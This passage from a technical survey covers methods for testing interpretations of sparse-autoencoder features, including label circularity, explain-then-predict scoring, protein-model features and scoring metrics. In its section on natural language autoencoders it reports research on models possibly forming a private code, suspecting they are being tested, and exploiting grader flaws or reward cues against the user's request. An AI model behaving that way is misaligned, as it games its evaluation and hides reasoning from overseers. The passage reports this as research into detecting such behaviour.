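When a feature does not activate on text written from a description, either the description or the feature may be at fault. Tian and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by giving the generator only real examples, with the activating tokens marked. They told it to keep whatever all the examples had in common and to vary only what already varied among them. In early trials they had also included automated descriptions, but the resulting texts activated the features less often, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

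Generated texts need to be checked for copying from real examples and for similarity to one another. A generated text shared a run of five or more tokens with a real example in 3.1 percent of comparisons, slightly less than the 3.7 percent for two real examples. But two generated texts shared a run of at least two tokens in 27.9 percent of comparisons, against 18.0 percent for two real examples, so ten generated texts provide somewhat fewer than ten independent tests.

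Another check tested whether the human raters, who had found most of the failed texts indistinguishable from real examples, would say the same about any text. The raters also saw 16 texts that the generator had written for other features, and they called every one unrelated or only weakly related.

Tian and colleagues found one fault in the generated texts. In about 30 percent of them, the token meant to activate the feature had five or fewer tokens before it. These texts failed more often, perhaps because some features lacked context. Eight features with high interpretability scores fired on none of their new texts, and the token's early position might be the reason for three of them. Asking the generator for a longer lead-in should fix this.

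They also compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer. The average feature fired on 92 to 94 percent of its new texts in SAEs with about 65,000 features, and on 85 to 87 percent in those with a million. The trend remained when they changed the rules for excluding features and when they adjusted for how often features fire. A larger SAE may have a feature with a more specific description, but that feature is more likely to miss some of the text the description covers.

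### One language in two scripts

Paraphrases rarely keep the meaning exactly the same. Serbian allows a cleaner comparison because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one script into the other without loss. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to build a factorial set from 300 professionally translated sentences, each in English, Russian, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic. Each version has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which makes 300 × 4 × 3 = 3,600 texts.

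Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token. The overlap between two texts is the intersection over union of their sets of active features, averaged over all layers.

| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | script | 0.73 |
| English and its English paraphrase | wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | language | 0.50 |
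| English and the Russian paraphrase | script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | all of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the sentences share a meaning, so the gap between them is good evidence that some features track meaning across languages, but it doesn't show whether a particular feature does. To test individual features, Karne selected cases where a feature fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, and where the feature's automated description on Neuronpedia named a topic rather than a script or a spelling. If the feature tracks that topic, it should also fire on the other versions of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it did not.

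| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

The features were silent on 77 to 96 percent of the unrelated sentences, so they weren't firing indiscriminately. Karne selected the cases by whether the features fired in English and Russian, so the gap between those two languages and Serbian in this table is probably too large. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. In layer 16 there is no clear difference between them, but in layer 53 the features miss Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95 percent interval 1.23 to 1.48), and nothing in the descriptions suggests this.

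Karne suggests, plausibly, that the model has seen little Serbian Cyrillic in training, but the study doesn't test this. Changing the script also changes the tokens, and words average about 2.3 tokens in Cyrillic and 2.0 in Latin. The difference in token counts explains only about 3 percent of the variation in overlap between the two scripts, though Karne did not run the same check on the misses.

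Karne read 60 of the missed sentences and judged that only 58 percent of them at least partly contained the concept in the feature's description, although 92 percent of the descriptions at least partly fit their features' top examples. One feature described as "emergency preparedness" fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic one. Going by its description, it arguably should not have fired on any of the four. The percentages in the table therefore measure how consistently a feature responds to different versions of a sentence. Measuring recall for the described concept would require labelling the sentences for that concept, including those on which the feature fired.

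### Errors in the written inputs

The generator can get the meaning wrong. Karne used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the English paraphrases and translate them, then kept only candidates that a separate model rated as close in meaning to the originals. Native speakers still found that the meaning had changed in 74 of the 300 Serbian paraphrases, compared with 11 in English and 10 in Russian. They corrected the faulty sentences instead of discarding them, which kept the harder ones in the set. An automatic similarity score can't replace a human reader, especially in languages that the generator writes less well. At a minimum, someone should read a random sample of each kind of input and report the share of wrong labels.

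A subtler fault is a giveaway, meaning anything besides the concept that separates the positives from the negatives. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for sentences with words such as "vital" and "imperative", it wrote earnest remarks about health, teamwork and the environment. If the negatives had come from web pages, a feature for earnest advice would have looked like a feature for importance. Using the same generator for both kinds of input, with the same topics and lengths, helps prevent this. The researcher can then delete the concept words and train a simple classifier on the remaining text. If the classifier can still separate positives from negatives, the inputs contain a giveaway.

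Text written for a test can also be unlike anything the model normally reads. Ma and colleagues put stray tokens into web pages, and the *AxBench* prompt accepts passages that aren't entirely coherent overall. A feature might respond to this oddness, and inserting unrelated words in the same way would test for that. Generators also repeat words. One 20-word list that GPT-3.5 wrote for Huang and colleagues contains "crucial" twice. The best safeguard is to repeat the test on natural text, for example by collecting real sentences that contain "sorry" and having annotators mark which are apologies. If the feature behaves differently on natural sentences, those results are the better guide to how it behaves in use.

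Estimating precision also requires natural text, because whoever writes the test inputs decides how common the concept is. Suppose a feature fires on every positive and on 1 percent of negatives. Its precision is 0.99 in a set that is half positives, but about 0.09 in natural text where the concept is present at one position in 1,000.

Some researchers save effort by writing only the positives and using an existing dataset as the negatives. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that these labels are incomplete, because some of the supposed negatives may contain the concept. For example, if 100 generated pictures of dogs are mixed with 10,000 ordinary photographs, 300 of which also show a dog, a perfect dog detector fires on 400 pictures. Only 100 of those are labeled as dogs, so its measured precision is 0.25. To avoid penalizing such detectors, researchers often choose measures that ignore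 the missing labels, but these measures tend to favor interpretations that are too narrow.

As one remedy, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest ignoring the prompts and having another model label every input, generated or not. Another is to measure only recall on the generated inputs and measure precision on natural text, as Huang and colleagues did. People can label the natural text, and they need to label only the inputs on which the feature fires.

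## Keeping the labels independent of the feature and its explanation

Labels can support an interpretation only if they could also have counted against it. If the feature's activations or the explanation being tested influenced the labels, the test is circular, because some of the agreement is guaranteed and the score will be high whether or not the interpretation is true. This can happen even if nobody copies activations into the labels, through ordinary decisions about which texts to read, when to stop improving a rule, what to show a language model and which of several thousand features to write about.

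### Texts and rules that the feature has shaped

The most obvious mistake is to test an interpretation on the texts that suggested it. Suppose a reader can recognize 1,000 unrelated themes, each present in a fifth of all texts. The chance that five random texts all share one particular theme is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003, but the chance that they share at least one of the 1,000 is about 27 percent. When they do, a careful reader will find a shared theme, and all five texts will fit the interpretation because the reader chose it to fit them. Five new texts would all fit by luck only about three times in 10,000.

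An interpretation fitted too closely to the text used to form it will score much lower on new text. To guard against this, researchers can split the corpus before anyone reads it, and use one part to form interpretations and the other to test them. They should split it by whole documents, since passages from the same document tend to share a topic and vocabulary. They should also remove duplicates, which are common in web text.

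Repeatedly revising a rule to fit the feature can make it circular, because the rule ends up describing the feature instead of the concept. Bricken and colleagues' rule for DNA wrongly rejects sequences that contain spaces, so allowing spaces would be a reasonable change. But their feature tends to miss the first few tokens of a sequence, and changing the rule to skip those tokens would make it match the feature better while identifying DNA less accurately.

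Testing on new text won't reveal that a labelling rule was fitted to the feature, because the rule will go on fitting it. One sign of the problem is an exception in the rule that the concept's definition doesn't explain. Another is a score that rises with each version of the rule while the rule's agreement with blinded annotators stays the same or falls. A good test of any change to the rule is whether someone who knows the subject but has never seen the activations would also make it. Researchers can publish the scores of the first and last versions together, and check the final rule against a sample that people have labelled blind.

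### Explain-then-predict scoring

Language models now write many of the explanations and often score them too. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used method, which produced the GPT-4 explanations that Huang and colleagues tested. An explainer model reads texts marked with a feature's activations and writes an explanation. A second model reads the explanation and some new text, and predicts the activation at every token. The score is usually the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

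Bricken and colleagues used the same method with Claude and gave the two stages different examples.

| Kind of example | For writing the explanation | For testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 10 | 6 |
| Twelve weaker ranges of activation, two from each | 24 | 24 |
| Random text | 5 | 10 |
| The feature's top tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 49 | 60 |

The examples in the fourth row are near misses. For a feature that fires on "the" in writing about machine learning, they contain "the" in other kinds of text. Each test example had nine tokens, so the model made 540 predictions per feature. It made them in a new conversation, where it saw the explanation and the shuffled texts but none of the feature's real activations.

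A small leak remained because Claude sometimes failed to mark where its answer began. The predicting model then received the explainer's full reasoning, which could mention particular words that activate the feature. This happened for 13 percent of SAE features and 19 percent of neurons. Bricken and colleagues compared long and short explanations and found no significant difference in their scores.

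Hiding the activations prevents the predicting model from copying the answers. The two models also can't get a high score just by agreeing with each other, because the score depends on the feature's real values. But if they share a misconception, their errors can cancel out. Suppose a feature fires on insects and spiders. The explainer counts spiders as insects and writes "insects". The predicting model also counts spiders as insects, so it correctly predicts that the feature will fire on them. The score is perfect, although the explanation is wrong. With labels from a zoological database, every spider would count as a false alarm.

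A good feature can also look bad when the explainer and the predicting model lack the same ability. If neither can decode base64, the explainer will probably not discover that a feature fires on base64 that encodes readable text, and the predicting model couldn't use that explanation even if the explainer found it.

OpenAI warns in its announcement of the same title that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Huang and colleagues found many errors in such explanations, and little or no sign that the neurons played the causal role the explanations implied. OpenAI also reports that scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations after seeing the neurons' activations on them. This is a sensible way to improve explanations, but the counterexamples can't then serve as test cases.

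The predicting model may also barely use the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied this in a related task, where a language model reads an explanation of a text classifier and predicts the classifier's answers on new texts. They chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which means a model that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, models that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7, so they must have matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. Since they had no explanation, they were probably making many of the same mistakes themselves.

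Explanations added little to these scores. In one test, the classifier had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method explained "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", which it treated as evidence against the class. Another used "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". The average score was 0.712 with either explanation.

Using a different company's model as the judge may not help much. Three models from different developers agreed on about 85 percent of their predictions, though some of this agreement presumably came from texts that all three classified correctly. A fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, behaved differently, and explanations did not improve its predictions.

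Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" is meant to make the predicting model rely on the explanation. Poché and colleagues tried an explanation that only revealed which class each label stood for, and it beat every real method. They recommend including such a leaky explanation as a baseline and using several predicting models. The shortcut is probably weaker for features, because there are no class names from which to guess the answer. Researchers should still measure how well the predicting model does with no explanation, or with another feature's explanation.

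### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders go further, since their training depends on two models agreeing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the method, which describes all of a layer's activations at one token instead of a single feature. The verbalizer, a copy of the model under study, turns the activations into a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, a second copy, turns the paragraphs back into activations. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the company counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

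This training doesn't require the explanations to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of one. Reconstruction got only slightly worse when they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French. But the explanations contained many false claims about the input text, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training while reconstruction improved. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, an explanation named a source that the text didn't mention.

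The reconstructor can't reliably detect such errors. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. Claims were more often true when they described general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred across several tokens.

Anyone can check a claim about the input by reading the input, but a claim about what the model is planning or suspects needs other evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such evidence in several places, and the table lists some of their checks on Claude Opus 4.6.

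| Claim in the explanations | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model plans to end a couplet with "rabbit" | Change the explanation to "mouse" and push the model's activations in that direction | The rhyme changed as intended about half the time |
| The model thinks an English-speaking user is really Russian | Search the training data | Some prompts were in English translation, with answers still in the original language |
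| The model reports its own answer, 491, instead of a tool's 492 | Trace which SAE features influenced the answer | Its own earlier answer had more influence than the tool's |
| The model suspects that it is being tested | Make the prompts of 11 tests more realistic | The explanations mentioned testing equally often or less often |

The training data is the most independent of these sources, because its flaws existed regardless of what the autoencoder wrote. The rhyme test is less independent, because the reconstructor, which is half of the system under test, produced the change in activations. Adding a representation of "mouse" might also have promoted that word directly. A second experiment avoided that possibility. When a prompt rewarded even numbers, the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation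 and changed the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers more often.

They also used tests with known answers. On five of these, the explanations became more informative during training, although on one, accuracy rose only from 83 to 86 percent. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that its developers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. The developers had taught it about these flaws with documents describing a fictional Oxford study. Agents that could read the autoencoder's explanations often identified the cause, and the explanations sometimes named the study. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some information about the study, and it may have drawn on those instead of the activations. This matters little if the aim is to uncover what the model has learned, but it weakens the evidence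 that a particular activation encoded the study.

### A protein study with separate checks

Biological databases offer labels that don't depend on a language model's judgment. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used such labels to test a language model's descriptions of features. They examined 141 rarely firing features of a sparse autoencoder trained on a middle layer of Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins.

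They first gave each feature an intruder test, which doesn't require a description of the feature. In each trial, they showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 five stretches of protein, each 33 amino acids long with some highlighted. In four of them, the highlights showed where the feature fired. The fifth, the intruder, was centered on a place where a different feature fired, and Claude had to pick it out. Claude's accuracy over 5,640 trials was 0.343, compared with 0.2 for guessing, and 17 features passed by reaching an accuracy of at least 0.5.

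The feature fires at the center of each of the four real examples, so if the intruder's highlights had been placed at random, a program could have scored 0.804 just by choosing the stretch whose center wasn't highlighted. To prevent this, Jedryszek and Crook copied the intruder's highlighted positions from another real example of the feature. A program that saw only the positions then scored 0.204.

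Claude could still succeed without recognizing anything about structure or function. A rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted scored 0.363, slightly better than Claude, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with Claude also passed with the rule. In the 150 trials where the intruder and the real examples had the same most common highlighted amino acid, Claude's accuracy was 0.153, no better than guessing, although it could see each protein's name and nearby annotations. The prompt had told Claude to consider amino acid identity first, which probably made this worse.

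A feature that fires only on cysteine has a clear interpretation, so these passes are correct, but they give almost no evidence that Claude can recognize biological context. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with the same amino acids as the real examples when context is what matters.

### Amino acids, zinc and the HRD motif

In a separate step, the same model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature. The descriptions of the 17 features that passed all named a kind of amino acid, and 16 also named a context, such as a zinc-binding site. Before calculating any results, Jedryszek and Crook decided by hand which labels would count for each claim. They then measured fold enrichment, which is how many times more common the label is where the feature fires than in a background set of positions.

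We counted a claim as holding if the 95 percent interval for its enrichment was entirely above 1. All 17 claims about amino acids held, with enrichments from 6.1 to 84.9. This was expected, because the explainer had been shown the highlighted amino acids and only had to name them. Of the 16 claims about context, 11 held.

For the context claims, the background consisted only of amino acids of the kind named in the description. In these proteins, zinc binds mainly to cysteine and histidine, so a feature that fired on cysteines at random would hit zinc sites far more often than one that fired on amino acids at random. It would look like a zinc detector even if it didn't respond to zinc binding. Comparing it only with other cysteines and histidines removes most of this advantage.

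| Context claim | Enrichment against all amino acids | Enrichment against the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Histidine in the HRD motif | 4,516 | 114 |
| Zinc-binding sites (four features) | 23 to 79 | 6 to 13 |
| Glycine in loops | 1.85 | 1.13 |

The HRD motif is a sequence of histidine, arginine and aspartate found in protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. A feature that fired on random histidines would have an enrichment of 39.7 against all amino acids, because every HRD motif contains a histidine. Dividing this feature's enrichment of 4,516 by 39.7 gives the 114 in the last column, which is still strong evidence that the feature tracks the motif. It fired on nine of the 23 HRD motifs in the sample, and in proteins that contained the motif it fired nowhere else. But those nine were only about half of its firings, and the description doesn't explain the rest.

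The four zinc features had enrichments clearly above 1, although one had narrowly failed the intruder test, with an accuracy of 0.42, and is not among the 17. Depending on the feature, 33 to 70 percent of firings on cysteine or histidine were at annotated zinc sites.

The claim about the glycine feature held but was weak, because the share of the feature's firings that fell in loops was only 13 percent higher than the share of all glycines found there. Some claims also had little chance of holding. One feature supposedly fired on prolines at structural boundaries, but it fired on 86.5 percent of all prolines, so its enrichment could not exceed 1.16 in any context, and the actual value was 0.94. Two other claims failed on only four and seven firings in the claimed context, too few to rule them out.

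The explainer's input also contained some of the answers. Its examples came with up to six nearby annotations from Swiss-Prot, the database that later supplied many of the labels. If a description repeats "zinc finger" from an annotation, testing it on the same protein shows only that the explainer can copy. Jedryszek and Crook repeated the tests without any protein from the explainer's input, and every claim that had held in the original tests held again.

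They then removed all proteins that had supplied any example stretch for the feature, whether or not the explainer had seen it. This left one feature with no firings. The HRD feature had only two, neither on the motif, so its context claim could no longer be tested. A third feature, described as firing on runs of glutamine in disordered regions, no longer met the standard. Its enrichment was 2.23, with an interval from 0.82 to 3.60. The other verdicts stayed the same.

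Some dependence remains. The explainer had seen a note that the aspartate in an HRD motif was part of the enzyme's active site, which may have helped it recognize the motif. Jedryszek and Crook tested the HRD claim against the protein's amino acid sequence, so the labels didn't rely on that note. Removing individual proteins also leaves their relatives, which may have similar sequences and annotations. A program computed the labels for helices and loops from structures that Boltz had predicted, so an error by Boltz could affect both the feature and the label.

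An explainer may also have memorized the labels during training, even if it isn't shown them in the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared an automated system's explanations with those of human experts on six published tasks. The system seemed competitive with the experts, but the paper warns that language models may reproduce published findings from memory or by informed guessing. A model that recognizes a protein's name might recall its Swiss-Prot entry. Hiding the names would help, and so would using annotations published after the model was trained.

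The Boltz-1 results also show a weakness of explain-then-predict scoring. Ten of the 17 features fired on only a small share of the occurrences of their preferred amino acid. Jedryszek and Crook calculated how well a description that named the amino acid but omitted the context would predict these features. On random stretches of protein, the median correlation with the features' activations was 0.08. When half of the stretches were the feature's top examples and half were random, as in the usual version of the test, it rose to 0.47. The top examples contain many occurrences of the amino acid on which the feature fires and few on which it doesn't, so including them raises the score of a description that omits the context.

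### Choosing the best of thousands of features

Even independent labels can give a misleading score if a researcher also uses them to choose the feature. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, none of them related to the concept, and the researcher accepts every feature whose match with the labels has a p-value below 0.01. An unrelated feature passes this test 1 percent of the time, so about 164 features (16,384 × 0.01) will pass by chance. Any one of them would look like a discovery if the researcher didn't mention the other tests.

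The best match can also look impressive by chance. Suppose there are 200 labelled texts, half of which contain the concept, and every feature fires at random on half the texts. A typical feature will agree with about 50 percent of the labels, but the best of 16,384 features will agree with about 64 percent. On 200 new texts, that best feature will probably agree with only about 50 percent.

Testing on held-out data, labelled texts not used in the search, corrects for this. The researcher searches one set, fixes the feature and its threshold, and reports the score on the other. If all 164 chance matches are tested again at the same level, only one or two will pass. But if the researcher uses the second result to choose another feature, the second set has become part of the search, and the final score has to come from a third set. A stricter p-value also reduces false matches. Dividing 0.01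 by 16,384 gives a cutoff of about 6 × 10⁻⁷, which keeps the chance of any false match at or below 1 percent but may reject real matches in a small sample.

Researchers also choose which features to study and how to filter them. Jedryszek and Crook tried keeping only features that reappeared when they trained the SAE from other random starting points. This kept 17 of the 141 features, of which nine passed the intruder test. It would have excluded all four zinc features and the HRD feature, so a filter can discard good features before anyone tests them. A simpler filter kept the 25 features with at least half of their firings on one amino acid, and 14 of those passed. They call this comparison exploratory because they thought of the simpler filter after seeing that it was related to Claude's accuracy on the same 141 features. They had also chosen the range of firing rates after finding no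 effect with an earlier design.

### Knockoffs

A statistical method called knockoffs estimates how many of the matches found in a search are due to chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied it to SAE features and labels for positive and negative movie reviews. The method creates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of each feature. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but they carry no extra information about the labels.

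A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the features and their knockoffs together. Each feature j gets a score, the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight:

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

If a feature adds nothing to what the other features reveal about the label, it is equally likely to beat its knockoff or lose to it. The number of features with scores at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless features have scores at or above t. To keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below q, the method selects features above the smallest t for which

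(1 + number with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

Enkhbayar set q to 0.1 and selected 129 of 512 features. For the ratio to be at most 0.1, no more than 11 features can have scored as far below zero as the selected features scored above it.

The 10 percent limit on false features applies to the average over many repetitions, so a single run can exceed it, and the paper is wrong to suggest that it holds for these 129 features. The guarantee also requires knockoffs that closely imitate the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, but SAE features are usually zero, so the imitation may be poor. The reported accuracy of 77.4 percent comes from the texts used to train the classifier, with no held-out test.

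The other 383 features aren't necessarily noise, although the paper treats them that way. A feature can match sentiment well and still fail if another feature carries the same information, and a weak but real match can fall below the threshold. The test also covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 features. Choosing them by activity didn't use the labels, so it didn't bias the test toward a match, but it probably excluded many rare and specific features. Passing the test shows only that a feature has some relation to sentiment, so testing a description such as "fires on praise for actors" requires labels for that description.

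### A short checklist

- Split the texts by document, or the proteins by family, before reading any activations. Keep separate sets for forming interpretations, choosing features and the final test.
- Write the labelling rule from the definition of the concept, save every version, and record the reason for each change.
- List everything the explainer saw, including names and annotations, and exclude those examples from the test.
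- Run the simplest alternative on the same test, such as a single keyword, a single amino acid or no explanation at all.
- Get at least one set of labels from a source other than the explainer, the judge or the model under study.
- Report how many features, concepts and thresholds were tried, and take the winner's score only from the final test.

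## Scoring the match between a feature and its labels

After labelling the text, a researcher has a label and an activation for each token and needs a score for how well the two match. Papers use many different measures, which often give conflicting results. When the concept is rare, some measures give almost the same score to a good interpretation and a bad one.

### One set of counts, eight scores

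Suppose a concept is present at 1,300 of a million tokens, making it about as common as Arabic script in Bricken and colleagues' training data. A feature fires on 1,000 tokens, and 810 of those have the concept.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |
| Feature silent | 490 | 998,510 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,300 | 998,700 | 1,000,000 |

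Precision is 810/1,000, or 0.81, and recall is 810/1,300, or 0.62. F1 and intersection over union (IoU) each combine false alarms and misses into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 810 / (1,000 + 1,300) ≈ 0.70

IoU = 810 / (810 + 190 + 490) ≈ 0.54

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall when they are far apart. A feature with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01 has an F1 of only 0.02. F1 also equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures always rank interpretations in the same order, and there is no need to report both.

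Accuracy is the share of all tokens on which the feature and the label agree. Here it is 99.93 percent, but that is only slightly better than a feature that never fires, which would get 99.87 percent.

Three other common measures can also take the strength of the activations into account.

- **Correlation** (Pearson's) measures how closely the activation and the label rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1.
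- **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random token with the concept has a higher activation than a random token without it. Ties count as half.
- **AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, comes from lowering the threshold step by step from the highest activation and averaging the precision over the whole range of recall.

The next table compares the feature with a version that fires on 10,000 more tokens, all without the concept, and with a feature that never fires. For simplicity, it treats all firings as equally strong.

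| Measure | The feature | With 10,000 more false alarms | Never fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.07 | undefined |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0 |
| IoU | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.93% | 98.93% | 99.87% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.21 | undefined |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| AUPRC | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

In the second version, more than nine in ten firings are wrong, but AUC hardly changes. The number of false alarms is measured against all the tokens that lack the concept, and 10,000 is only 1 percent of those. AUC therefore does not reflect how rare the concept is, which matters a great deal when interpreting a firing.

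F1 and IoU don't count tokens where the feature is inactive and the concept is absent. This makes them useful for rare concepts but inflates them for common ones. If a concept is present at half of all tokens, a feature that fires on every token has an F1 of 0.67. Neither score measures how strongly the feature fires.

Correlation takes activation strength into account, and variation in strength can lower a feature's score. Suppose a feature fires on every token with a rare concept and on no others, but its activations on those tokens are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. Its correlation with the yes-or-no labels is only about 0.87. A few extreme activations can lower the correlation much further.

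AUPRC doesn't depend on a single threshold, so a high value doesn't show that the threshold in the labelling specification is good. A useless feature has an AUPRC equal to the concept's base rate, so 0.5 is impressive for a concept present at one token in 1,000 but no better than chance for one present at half of them.

### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests to find which measures can distinguish a correct interpretation from one that is too narrow or too broad. Each test starts with a neuron and the labels for its correct or best-matching concept, introduces errors into the labels, and checks whether the score falls.

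The missing labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half. This imitates an interpretation that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that fires on all cats. If the neuron matched the original labels perfectly, its precision drops from 1 to about 0.5 and its recall stays at 1. The extra labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels doubles. This imitates an interpretation that is too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that fires only on dogs. Here, a neuron that matched the original labels perfectly keeps a precision of 1, but its recall drops to about 0.5.

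They ran both tests on real neurons from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched their concepts perfectly. The simulated concepts ranged in frequency from about half of all inputs to 1 in 10,000. They rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and counted a fall only if it exceeded 0.001. To pass, a measure had to fall in more than 90 percent of cases in all four versions of the test.

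Their "precision" and "recall" are again the reverse of the terms used here, and the same reversal applies to AUC and AUPRC. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the score fell.

| Measure, in the terms used here | Name in the paper | Missing labels: real / simulated | Extra labels: real / simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | same | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Cosine similarity | same | 99 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
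| F1 | same | 94 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| IoU | same | 94 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| AUPRC, label predicts firing | AUPRC | 96 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
| AUPRC, activation predicts label | inverse AUPRC | 99 / 100 | 96 / 89.5 |
| Precision | recall | 99 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Recall | precision | 46 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| AUC, label predicts firing | AUC | 95 / 100 | 59 / 60 |
| AUC, activation predicts label | inverse AUC | 53 / 60 | 100 / 100 |
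| Accuracy | same | 24 / 60 | 70 / 70 |

Of the 18 measures, only the first five in the table passed. The usual form of AUPRC, in which the activation predicts the label, was borderline. It failed only for simulated concepts present in about half of all inputs, so it should be safe for rare concepts.

Among the measures not in the table, the difference between a neuron's average activation with and without the concept failed the missing labels test. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each of two classes, failed one test or the other depending on whether the classes came from the labels or the firings. Spearman correlation, which uses the ranks of the activations instead of their values, failed both tests. A measure based on mutual information passed with some settings and failed with others.

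Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they repeated the tests on an image classifier with real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They did this because randomly chosen labels may seem a poor model of a description that is too narrow or too broad.

### Why rare concepts defeat most measures

Precision and recall each fail at every base rate, because precision ignores missed positives and recall ignores false alarms. Most of the other failures happen only when the concept is rare. If 1,300 of a million tokens have positive labels, deleting half of those labels changes 650 tokens and lowers accuracy by only 0.065 percentage points, although half of the feature's firings have become false alarms.

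Oikarinen and colleagues calculate how far each score should fall for a feature that matches its concept perfectly. If γ is the base rate, deleting half the labels lowers accuracy by γ/2, F1 by 1/3 and IoU by 1/2. The table also includes their simulated AUC results, which use the activation to predict the label.

| Base rate | Fall in accuracy | Fall in AUC | Fall in F1 | Fall in IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
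| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The difference in average activation fails for a similar reason. Deleting half the positive labels at random leaves the average activation on the remaining positives about the same. The examples that lost their labels now count as negatives, but there are already so many negatives that their average barely changes.

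SAE training pushes features to fire rarely, so they usually fall near the bottom of this table. There, a measure can distinguish good features from useless ones but fail to distinguish "cats" from "black cats".

A measure can pass both tests and still be unreliable. Cosine similarity passed, but adding the same constant to all of a neuron's activations changes the score, even though the next layer could cancel that constant exactly. Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the averages before computing cosine similarity, so Oikarinen and colleagues recommend it instead.

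They also compared the measures on units with known concepts, such as the final-layer neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. They scored every neuron against its correct concept and many wrong ones, then checked how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones. The result is itself an AUPRC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and nearly 0 for guessing. Correlation did best at 0.88, which measures how well it picks out the right concept, not the typical correlation between a neuron and its labels.

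Cosine similarity reached 0.87, F1 and IoU 0.81, and precision alone 0.67. AUPRC reached 0.84 when the label predicted the firing, but only 0.69 in its usual form. Oikarinen and colleagues think correlation and cosine similarity benefit from using the full activations, since no single threshold suits every neuron. They also warn that final-layer neurons may differ from hidden ones. A sensible report would give the base rate, precision and recall, which show what kind of error the feature makes, and add correlation or F1 for ranking interpretations.

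### Mixing top activations with random text

All these calculations assume labels for every token or for a fair sample. Labelling is expensive, so researchers often score an interpretation on a small set that is half top activations and half random text. This favors descriptions that are too broad.

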